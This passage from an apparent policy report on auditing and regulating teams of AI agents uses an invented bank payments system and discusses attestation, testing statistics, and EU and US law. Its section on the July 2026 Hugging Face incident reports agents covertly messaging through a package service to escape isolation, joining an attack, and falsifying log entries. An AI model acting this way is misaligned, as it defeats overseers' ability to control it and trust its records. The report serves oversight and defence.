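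The search works best on a fixed design. If agents can recruit helpers while they work, the software has to check the graph again after each change. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying teams of every shape. For this reason alone, a regulator could reasonably require high-stakes teams to keep a fixed structure.

### The Hugging Face incident

Even if every arrow in a graph is correct, the graph can omit an important one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity tests isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages in an internal service that supplied their software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the roughly 1,200 agents involved exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13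 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

The declared design had no arrows between these agents, so a search for links between them would have found nothing. A graph that included the package service and showed agents as able to write to anything they could reach would have revealed a possible path between them. At the bank, an inspector should likewise include shared folders, databases and software tools, even if nobody intends the agents to communicate through them.

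According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, and the agents had created a new one by 8 July. The company's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, about ten weeks after an agent left the first message. More records would not have solved the whole problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

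The incident is weak evidence of how often payment agents would behave this way, because these agents worked under reduced safeguards and many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. The counts are also approximate, because the agents exchanged some messages elsewhere and the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. But OpenAI's own account confirms that the actual structure differed from the declared one.

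### Logs, signed records and attestation

To compare the running system with the design, an inspector would normally start with logs. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs under an identifier unique to that copy of the agent. If two copies of the checking agent are running, the bank can then tell which one approved an order.

A log can show that every payment last month passed the checker, but not that every payment had to, because the unused retry route would leave no trace. Agents can also falsify entries. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases they found were small tests, although they could have missed subtler ones. The bank should therefore have the payment network and the release program keep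 their own logs, which the agents cannot change.

A signed record is harder to alter because the software adds a cryptographic signature to each entry, which lets an inspector detect later changes and identify the key that signed it. However, the signature does not prove that the entry was true. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such records to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes about itself. If someone replaced the checking agent's model with a cheaper one, the new model's approvals would still carry valid signatures.

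Configuration attestation can detect that replacement. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that runs just before an agent starts. It compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the agent from starting if anything differs. The hash is a short code calculated from the prompt, and it changes if even one character of the prompt changes. The prototype does not examine the program files or the computer the agent runs on, and it does not repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later.

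Sokolov proposes adding a security chip that measures the software as it loads and signs the result. A separate verifier compares the measurements with approved values. In a small experiment, this method detected a changed model measurement and an old result presented as new. The test used an emulated chip and a stand-in for the model, so it shows only that the procedure can work. An inspector would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and even if every measurement matched, the chip's report would not show that anyone had authorised a payment.

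A bank that rents its model may not be able to use hardware attestation, which *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes is usually unavailable for models that suppliers run in the cloud. The paper suggests replaying recorded inputs through the declared model and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. Models often choose their words partly at random, so one different answer proves little, but a pattern of differences could be convincing. Suppose the approved model gives the same verdict on 98% of orders when the bank runs them twice. In a replay of 1,000 orders, about 20 verdicts should differ from the record. If 100 differed, the bank would have good reason to ask the supplier what had changed.

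The table shows which problems each kind of evidence would reveal at the bank.

| Problem | Ordinary log | Signed record | Attestation of model, tools and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits last month's approvals | No | Yes | No |
| Someone replaces the checking agent's model | No | No | Yes |
| Agents exchange messages through a shared folder | Only if the log covers the folder | Only if the record covers the folder | No |
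| The checking agent approves a forged invoice | No | No | No |

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behaviour as well, by checking whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it is authorised to do. This could reveal a drafting agent that opens an unrelated folder. It would not help with the forged invoice, because approving orders is the checking agent's job.

### Testing whether the checker works

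Proof that a checker ran on every order doesn't establish that the checker is accurate. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a particular safety filter ran before an agent answered. The system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the proof or the answer. But in the same experiments, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A bank could therefore prove that it ran its checker on every order, even if the checker missed nearly half of what it should catch.

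The release program is fairly easy to test because it follows fixed rules. Four true-or-false conditions give 16 combinations, only one of which should release the money. An inspector can try all 16 and read the code. Zhu and colleagues found that in trials without a valid authorisation, two models requested a forbidden action 52% and 54% of the time. A program of this kind blocked every request, as expected, because it rejects invalid authorisations by design. The program also accepted false claims that a compromised signer had properly signed.

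The checking agent has to judge far more varied evidence, so the bank can only estimate its failure rate from a sample. Suppose it wrongly approves a share p of false orders. If the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

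The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim that the agent wrongly approves fewer than 1 in 10,000 false orders, the bank would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake in those trials would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300.

The trials also have to represent the orders that the bank will receive. It would be tempting to take 50 forged invoices and have software produce 600 variations of each. But if the agent misses one variation, it will probably miss others like it. With a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same original, the 30,000 trials would carry about as much information as

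30,000 / (1 + 599 × 0.1) ≈ 490

independent ones. The upper bound would then be about 1 in 160. Running the same order many times is useful for a different purpose. Reid and colleagues point out that a team can produce different outcomes from the same starting point, so repeated runs show how consistent it is on that order.

The bank also has to test the whole team, because agents that work well separately can fail together. For example, the drafting agent might write amounts in a format that the checking agent misreads. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as missing agents, delayed replies and corrupted messages. A tester could switch off the checking agent for an hour and see whether any payments leave the bank. Reid and colleagues also recommend starting in a closed test environment with few agents and limited powers, then making the tests gradually more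 realistic.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the system that the bank tested. If the supplier updates the model, the new version may catch different forgeries and miss some that the old one caught. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. For instance, an instruction to handle urgent orders quickly might make the checking agent less careful with orders that thieves mark as urgent. A new tool can change the agent's judgement and add an arrow to the graph, so the bank has to repeat the search for bypasses as well as the tests.

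Attestation can detect these changes but cannot show the bank whether they matter, because the hash changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake or adds an instruction to approve everything. Some changes would not affect the hash. Reid and colleagues note that agents adapt to their environment and to one another, so an agent that keeps notes between tasks may behave differently next month even if nobody edits its prompt.

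Repeating the full test after each model update could be expensive. At $2 a check, 30,000 trials cost $60,000, so testing four updates a year would cost $240,000. That is about $10 per payment for a bank that makes 25,000 large payments a year, but $240 for a bank that makes 1,000. These figures exclude the cost of creating realistic forgeries.

Validation time could be a bigger problem. According to PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025), financial institutions typically take one to three months to validate a risk model. If a supplier replaced its model every three months, a bank that took three months would finish validating each version just as the next one arrived. The bank could keep using the old version during the tests, but only for as long as the supplier offered it.

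PwC recommends giving the assembled team its own version number, separate from those of its agents, and reassessing an agent whenever the bank reuses it in another team. A regulator could require more retesting for larger changes. After a minor edit to a prompt, 300 trials without a failure would at least rule out a failure rate above 1%, while a new model would require the full test. The release program, which is the final control, is ordinary software that does not use the model, so it would not need new tests in either case.

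### Who could inspect

Much of the information an auditor needs belongs to companies that may not want to share it. The bank can show the auditor its permissions, logs and release program, but only the supplier may know which version of a rented model answered a request. The auditor also needs a copy of the system to test, because switching off the checking agent in the live system could delay clients' payments.

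The Hugging Face investigation shows how limited outside access can be, even with a cooperative company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than 1,000 transcripts and let them question its researchers. But OpenAI chose the dates, and the seven questions the two sides agreed on did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. The investigators could not query the main model involved or search the company's infrastructure data themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

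METR expects a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour to take weeks or months and to require deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An annual audit of a payments team would be a smaller job, but the auditor would still need a right to see the running system. Legal audit duties will achieve little if the bank can choose which records the auditor sees.

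Skills may be equally hard to obtain. An auditor has to understand payment fraud, access controls, statistics and language models, so one person will rarely be enough. Wijk and colleagues are specialists, but they had so much material that they gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free but another auditor might have to buy.

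The bank's two agents produce much less material, so an auditor could read the complete records of a sample of orders without AI help. A regulator could test the auditors, too. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed task and measuring their accuracy and speed. A regulator could also hide a retry route in a copy of the payments system and see which audit firms find it.

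Trade secrets are an obstacle, but probably a manageable one. The list of who can release a payment has little commercial value, while the bank's prompts and fraud rules could help competitors and thieves. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer's agent stays private and only the filter is public. The proof comes from a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can report exactly which code it is running. Using the enclave made responses and checks 25% to 38% slower. The computer cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, but still only $0.19 an hour. For the bank, the greater drawback is that a thief could study a public checker and practise deceiving it.

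If the checker's code is secret, attestation can prove that the code ran but not that it is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible solution in which a language model inspects the code inside the enclave and releases only a score. However, the model could make mistakes, or the developer could write the code to mislead it. For a few large banks, it would be simpler to let the regulator's staff read the code under a duty of confidentiality.

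## What current law and standards require, and of whom

Neither the EU's AI Act nor guidance from the US standards institute NIST requires a particular arrangement of AI agents. The AI Act has one narrow structural rule, that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications, and general duties that may lead designers to add controls such as approval gates. These findings come from a search of EU law and NIST's publications up to October 2026. The search did not cover Chinese law, the text of Singapore's framework or most financial regulation, so it could have missed a mandate elsewhere.

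| Rule or guidance | Status | What it requires about structure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing specific to teams of agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding from December 2027 | Two people must confirm a biometric identification |
| European standards that support the AI Act | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for firms that follow them | The drafts do not cover agents that delegate to one another |
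| Digital Operational Resilience Act, for EU financial firms | Binding since January 2025 | Nothing specific to teams of agents |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5, for American brokers | Binding | The broker must control the checks on orders |
| NIST's guidance on agents | Voluntary | The security controls for teams are still at the proposal stage |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | General principles |

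### The EU AI Act's general duties

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, judging people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. The provider, which supplies the system, must manage its risks throughout its life, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure.

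These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that the Act has no legal category for agents. A system's purpose decides whether it is high-risk, whatever its architecture. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while an agent of the same design that summarises meetings only has to meet transparency duties. Agents that process invoices and trigger payments become high-risk if they also judge whether people are creditworthy. The invented bank's payments team doesn't do that, so it would probably fall outside the high-risk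 rules, even though one mistake could cost the bank $1 million.

Where the duties apply, they may still require some structure. Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model "do not delete files" cannot satisfy the cybersecurity duty, because the model might delete them anyway. An agent that summarises emails should have a connection that only lets it read them. They also argue that somebody must be able to intervene before an action, not just review it afterwards, if the action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

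But they would not send every payment to a person for approval. A rule that all financial actions need approval treats a routine small payment like a large one that might breach sanctions. They want software to decide how much oversight each action needs, and to hold up only the steps that depend on an unapproved action. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but an inspector would find this system much harder to check than a fixed limit of $1 million.

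Nannini and colleagues believe that a provider is barred from putting a high-risk agent on the EU market if the agent's behaviour drifts after the initial assessment and the provider can't trace the drift, because the provider then can't show that the system still complies. This is their strictest conclusion, and they recommend keeping dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules.

These are plausible readings of general duties, but a regulator or court could disagree. In April 2026, when the paper appeared, the EU's AI Office still described its views on agents as "only preliminary". Even on the paper's reading, the Act does not specify how many agents a team needs or which agent should check another's work.

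It's also unclear whether a team of agents counts as one system or several. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an orchestrator with three specialist agents. If the specialists are only internal components, the team may be one system with one assessment. If suppliers also sell the specialists separately, there could be four systems, and each might have to meet the requirements on its own.

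### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Nannini and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, whereas for other high-risk systems the need for a person to intervene beforehand depends on the risk. But the Act lets EU or national law remove the two-person requirement, if that law considers it disproportionate, in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

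The rule resembles the repaired payments draft in some ways. Its trigger is a specific action, and it requires separate checks by people who are able to do them. It does not set a minimum detection rate, though. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm 1% of false matches. If they shared 30% of their failures, the figure would be

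0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 3.5%.

The two reviewers seem likely to make the same mistakes, since they may be looking at the same blurred photograph. Nannini and colleagues also cite Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

Article 14(5) mandates a structure for human review, but not for the AI system that produces the match, which could be a single model or a large team of agents. Two checking agents could not replace the two human reviewers. The duty does not yet apply, so there is no record of how well it works.

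### Harmonised standards

The details of the AI Act's duties will come largely from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the European Commission's request. Providers can choose whether to follow them, but once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers.

Most providers of systems with a listed purpose will assess their own compliance. Biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products will generally need one. For most other systems, nobody outside the company has to examine the system's structure before it goes on sale, which makes the content of the standards more important.

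According to Nannini and colleagues, the drafts don't cover delegation between agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while it works. A provider could therefore follow every standard and still have no agreed method for handling the risks of agents working together. But most of the drafts were confidential, so they inferred much of the content from the drafts' official scope. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026, and the final versions may differ.

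International standards have similar gaps. ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people, has no method for tracing those effects through a chain of agents. Suppose the bank's drafting agent sends a foreign invoice to a translation agent, which passes it to an outside service. The drafting agent's assessment may not mention the resulting risk to the people named in the invoice. A draft ISO/IEC guide to human oversight assumes that one system presents its results to a reviewer, but a team of agents may produce many intermediate results that no person sees.

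A harmonised standard could be a good place for a structural requirement. It could describe a gate outside the model as one accepted way to control irreversible actions, and a provider with a better design could prove compliance in another way. This would reduce the risk of locking in an outdated design, but the requirement would be weaker than a mandate, and the provider would usually judge its own alternative.

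### Listing actions instead of classifying designs

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start by listing everything its agent can do to the outside world, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They consider this more important than classifying the agent's architecture, because the list determines which laws apply. For each tool, the provider asks four questions:

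- Does it process personal data?
- Does it connect to an internet-connected product or a related service?
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
- Does it operate in a regulated sector?

At the bank, data-protection law would usually apply to a tool that reads invoices, because invoices often name people, and financial regulation would apply to the tool that sends payments. If the bank later gave the team of agents a tool for judging loan applicants, the team would become high-risk under the AI Act, even if nothing else about its design changed.

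This is a sensible way to find the relevant law, and it supports using a list of actions to trigger a mandate. Such a list is much less useful for judging whether a team of agents is safe, because two banks could have identical lists while one of them let a single agent hold every permission. The paper itself calls for limits outside the model, which is a requirement about architecture.

A list of separate actions can also hide dangerous sequences. An agent with k tools can combine them in up to kⁿ ways over n steps. With 10 tools and 6 steps, that is 1 million possible sequences, too many for the provider to test. A gate in front of the payment network would cover every sequence that ends in a payment, including untested ones.

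### NIST's voluntary guidance

The United States has no general AI statute, and Nannini and colleagues describe its federal approach as mainly enforcement after misconduct. NIST's work on agents is voluntary, including the ten tenets for agent identity by Booth and colleagues. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for shared protocols, and research on how agents can prove their identity to people and to one another.

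A separate NIST project could eventually produce more detailed requirements for teams. NIST is writing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general baseline. The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy measures.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses, including one for a single agent and one for several agents. (An executive order has required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" since September 2026.) On 20 October 2026, the only draft on the project's page was an outline for predictive AI, and the multi-agent overlay had only a short description.

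The finished overlay could still become binding for some organisations. US federal agencies must choose controls for their own systems from the same catalogue, which already includes separation of duties. If the overlay explained how to apply that control to AI agents, federal agencies might adopt the overlay and require their suppliers to follow it. State law can also give a voluntary standard some legal force. Colorado's AI law, for example, offers companies a legal defence linked to standards, although Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the law had been delayed and might be repealed.

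The overlays would address only part of the problem, because they are designed to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In the sepsis experiment, the teams' programs missed patients to save money, which a team could do while keeping every record confidential, accurate and available.

### Singapore and financial regulation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published what Nannini and colleagues call the first national governance framework specifically for agentic AI. Its main principles are to limit risks in advance, design systems with those risks in mind and keep people meaningfully accountable. An approval gate would fit these principles, but they do not by themselves require one.

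For the invented bank, existing financial law may matter more than any AI law. Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies to manage technology risks, report incidents, test whether their systems can withstand disruption, and oversee their technology suppliers. The company that supplied the bank's agents could therefore have to accept contract terms that the law prescribes. Supervisors could also oversee that company directly if they designated it as critical to the financial sector.

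This law works mostly like a management-based requirement, so the bank could choose its own remedy for a failure of its checking agent.

The SEC's rule for brokers is more specific about structure. It applies whether an order comes from a person, a conventional program or a team of agents, so it didn't need to define an AI agent.

### When agents belong to different organisations

A payments mandate would obviously apply to the bank when the bank runs every agent, but it is harder to decide who should be responsible when agents from several organisations work together. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents are certain to share. They identify who is in a position to act on each risk, but make no policy recommendations.

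Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, as an insurer might for its internal claims process. A law can require that organisation to change any part of the team of agents, but different companies may have supplied the model, the agent software and the final system. Under the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A bank that bought a general office assistant and used it to judge loan applicants could therefore become the provider.

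Under data-protection law, an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why the agent processes personal data also remains legally responsible, however independently the agent works. Spain's data-protection authority took this position in its February 2026 guidance on agents, as summarised by Nannini and colleagues.

Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. For example, 50 companies and banks might exchange invoices and payments on one platform. Each member would sign a common rulebook once, whereas negotiating separate rules for every pair would take 1,225 agreements (50 × 49 / 2). A legislator could make the platform's operator responsible for the rulebook and require it to exclude members whose agents break the rules.

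Such a platform would separate some duties by default, because the supplier's agent issues the invoice and the bank's agent approves the payment. But Reid and colleagues warn that organisations with different incentives create new kinds of failure. For instance, a supplier benefits from fast approval and might build an agent that presses for it. The bank could not inspect or shut down that agent unless the rulebook allowed it. Both agents could also run on the same model and misread the same invoice.

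Under EU law, each provider of a high-risk AI system must manage the risks of its own system. Nannini and colleagues found no instrument that says how to combine the providers' assessments when one provider's agent delegates to another's. Every provider could therefore complete its own assessment without anyone examining the handoff.

In open environments, agents work over public infrastructure with no central authority. The bank's agent might find a currency-conversion service on the internet and use it at once. The AI Act calls for written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the provider can't have one with a service that nobody knew about when the system went on sale. Nannini and colleagues note that the operators of such tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories.

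Reid and colleagues consider two ways to work in this tier. An organisation can tightly restrict what its agents do, or let general-purpose agents operate under rules from many bodies. The first option seems much safer for an agent that handles large payments.

A national regulator can require the bank to control the point at which money leaves, however many outside agents contributed to the order, and to treat those agents' messages as claims to verify. The regulator cannot dictate the architecture of an unknown agent abroad, but the bank's duty would work in all three tiers because it always falls on an organisation the regulator can identify and fine.

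It would do little about harm that spreads across a market. If thousands of agents reacted to the same false report, prices could collapse even if each bank's gate worked correctly. Preventing that would require duties on whoever runs the shared infrastructure, such as an exchange that can halt trading.

### Reporting incidents with several causes

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. In September 2025, the European Commission sought comments on draft guidance about what to report (*AI Act*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the draft generally treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in an AI system's performance.

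In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and one event. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and markets lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes. They also cite German fuel prices, which rose as pricing algorithms responded to one another without explicit agreement. They want the guidance to cover interactions between systems and gradual harm, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents.

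The gap could matter for a power grid if one company's agent forecast demand in megawatts and another company's agent read the number as kilowatts and cut the supply. Each agent might work as its own documentation describes, yet together they would cause a blackout. Each provider could then argue that its own system had not malfunctioned, unless the law treated the pair as one system, whose performance clearly deviated from the plan.

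The trading and fuel examples are weaker criticisms of this guidance. Neither use is among the high-risk purposes that Nannini and colleagues list, so making those events reportable would probably require a change to the Act's list of purposes, not just better wording in the guidance.

The Commission may since have revised the draft. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists it among the guidance planned for that year. A web search found no final text, so the criticism can only be judged against the draft. The duty to report comes from the Act itself. Commission guidelines are generally not legally binding, as Nannini and colleagues note, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues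 call these guidelines binding.

American guidance is broader on this point. According to National Law Review, the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which "one or more" agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. They also define near misses. But they count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed. If hidden text in an invoice made the bank's drafting agent attempt a payment, that would be an ordinary security incident, while the same attempt without such a prompt could be a control incident. A reporting rule for payments should cover both, because the money would be lost either way.

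### Trade law and design rules

A government that mandates an architecture may also have to justify it to other governments. Under Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base compulsory product requirements on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate".

A law requiring all payment software to contain three agents would clearly be a design rule. Other governments would have good reason to complain if domestic suppliers already sold that arrangement and foreign suppliers did not. A law barring any single party from both preparing and releasing a payment would be easier to defend, because suppliers could meet it with agents, ordinary programs or staff.

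The words "wherever appropriate" allow some design rules. A regulator could argue that misdirected payments are too rare for a performance limit to work alone, and that a gate is the only dependable way to stop an unapproved payment. Its case for requiring a set number of checking agents would be weaker, because the benefit of each extra checker depends on how often the checkers fail together.

Under the agreement, members must also restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires, and use relevant international standards where these are effective and appropriate. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues knew of no announced ISO/IEC project devoted to the architecture of agents. A country that acted now would have no international standard to follow. If one appeared later, the country might have to explain why its own rule differed.

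These limits may not apply to the invented bank's mandate. The agreement concerns products, while a duty on how a bank releases money regulates a service, and it is debatable whether software delivered online counts as a product. The WTO's separate agreement on services allows financial regulators to take measures to protect depositors and the stability of the financial system. A government would therefore have a stronger legal position if it regulated how banks release payments than if it specified the design of the software they may buy.

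## Regulating the team's structure compared with regulating the model

A government could instead regulate the company that developed the agents' model and let the bank arrange its agents however it likes. The EU and California already regulate model developers. These rules cover few companies and can make a model safer for everyone who uses it, but they do much less about mistakes that depend on how a bank connects its agents.

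### How model-level rules work

A model-level rule needs a test that selects the models it covers. The usual test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train the model. For most language models, this is roughly

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The result is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported.

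The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains two EU thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model that can generate language usually counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations. The AI Act requires the provider of such a model to document it, give information to companies that build systems on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act itself sets the higher threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Above that, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk, meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model doesn't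 belong in this category, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

American rules tend to use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The table compares both thresholds with training figures from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
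|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

On this estimate, GPT-5 would not have met the American threshold, although it was one of the strongest models of 2025.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

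California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A Utah bill with similar thresholds would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It failed in 2026 after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

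In early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the bill preserves state rules for deployers and users. A state law on how banks release payments would be such a rule, so the bill by itself probably wouldn't block a structural mandate.

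### The advantages of regulating developers

A regulator can keep track of developers far more easily than of everyone who uses their models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in the following months. The number of organisations that might use agents for high-stakes work is much larger.

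Suppose that 2,000 banks each had a team of payment agents, and that inspecting each team took two people two weeks. One round of inspections would take 8,000 person-weeks. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Working 44 weeks a year, that many people would need about five years to finish the round. Banking supervisors would probably do the inspections instead, but they would still have to find people who understood agents.

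Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. They have the training records and, unlike most banks that rent the models, can examine or change their internals. If a developer makes a model better at ignoring instructions hidden in invoices, every bank that uses it benefits without adding agents.

Rules on models can also cover activities that no list of high-stakes tasks would include. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in cybersecurity tests run by their developer, OpenAI. A law on payments or hospitals would not have applied to those tests, but the AI Act gave the Commission a basis for questioning OpenAI about them.

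### How developers can stay below a threshold

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A developer can also use less compute through distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds also don't count inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Running a team of agents is one way to use more inference, so a company could build a capable team from a model that falls below every threshold.

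Changes made after the original training create another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-5, that would be about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, so a company could greatly change a model's behaviour without taking on a provider's duties.

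A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models pass 10²⁵, leaving the regulator less time for the most dangerous ones. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

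*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a definition that covers models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best available. It would stay current longer than a definition based on counting operations, because the standard rises as the technology improves, and it can include a team of agents as well as a model. However, regulators would have to agree on the benchmarks, and a developer would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied. Counting operations is crude, but a developer can do it before training starts.

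Having fewer companies to inspect is only a partial advantage, because enforcement also depends heavily on what developers disclose. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Commission had received incident reports from AI companies but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results.

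### A discriminatory whole made of compliant parts

Even a well-enforced model rule would cover only one component of a team. The sepsis experiment showed that the same model can keep to a safety goal when it works alone and abandon it in a team. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) apply a similar argument to bank lending in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. All three work at the AI lab of Santander, a large Spanish bank, but they write that their views are their own.

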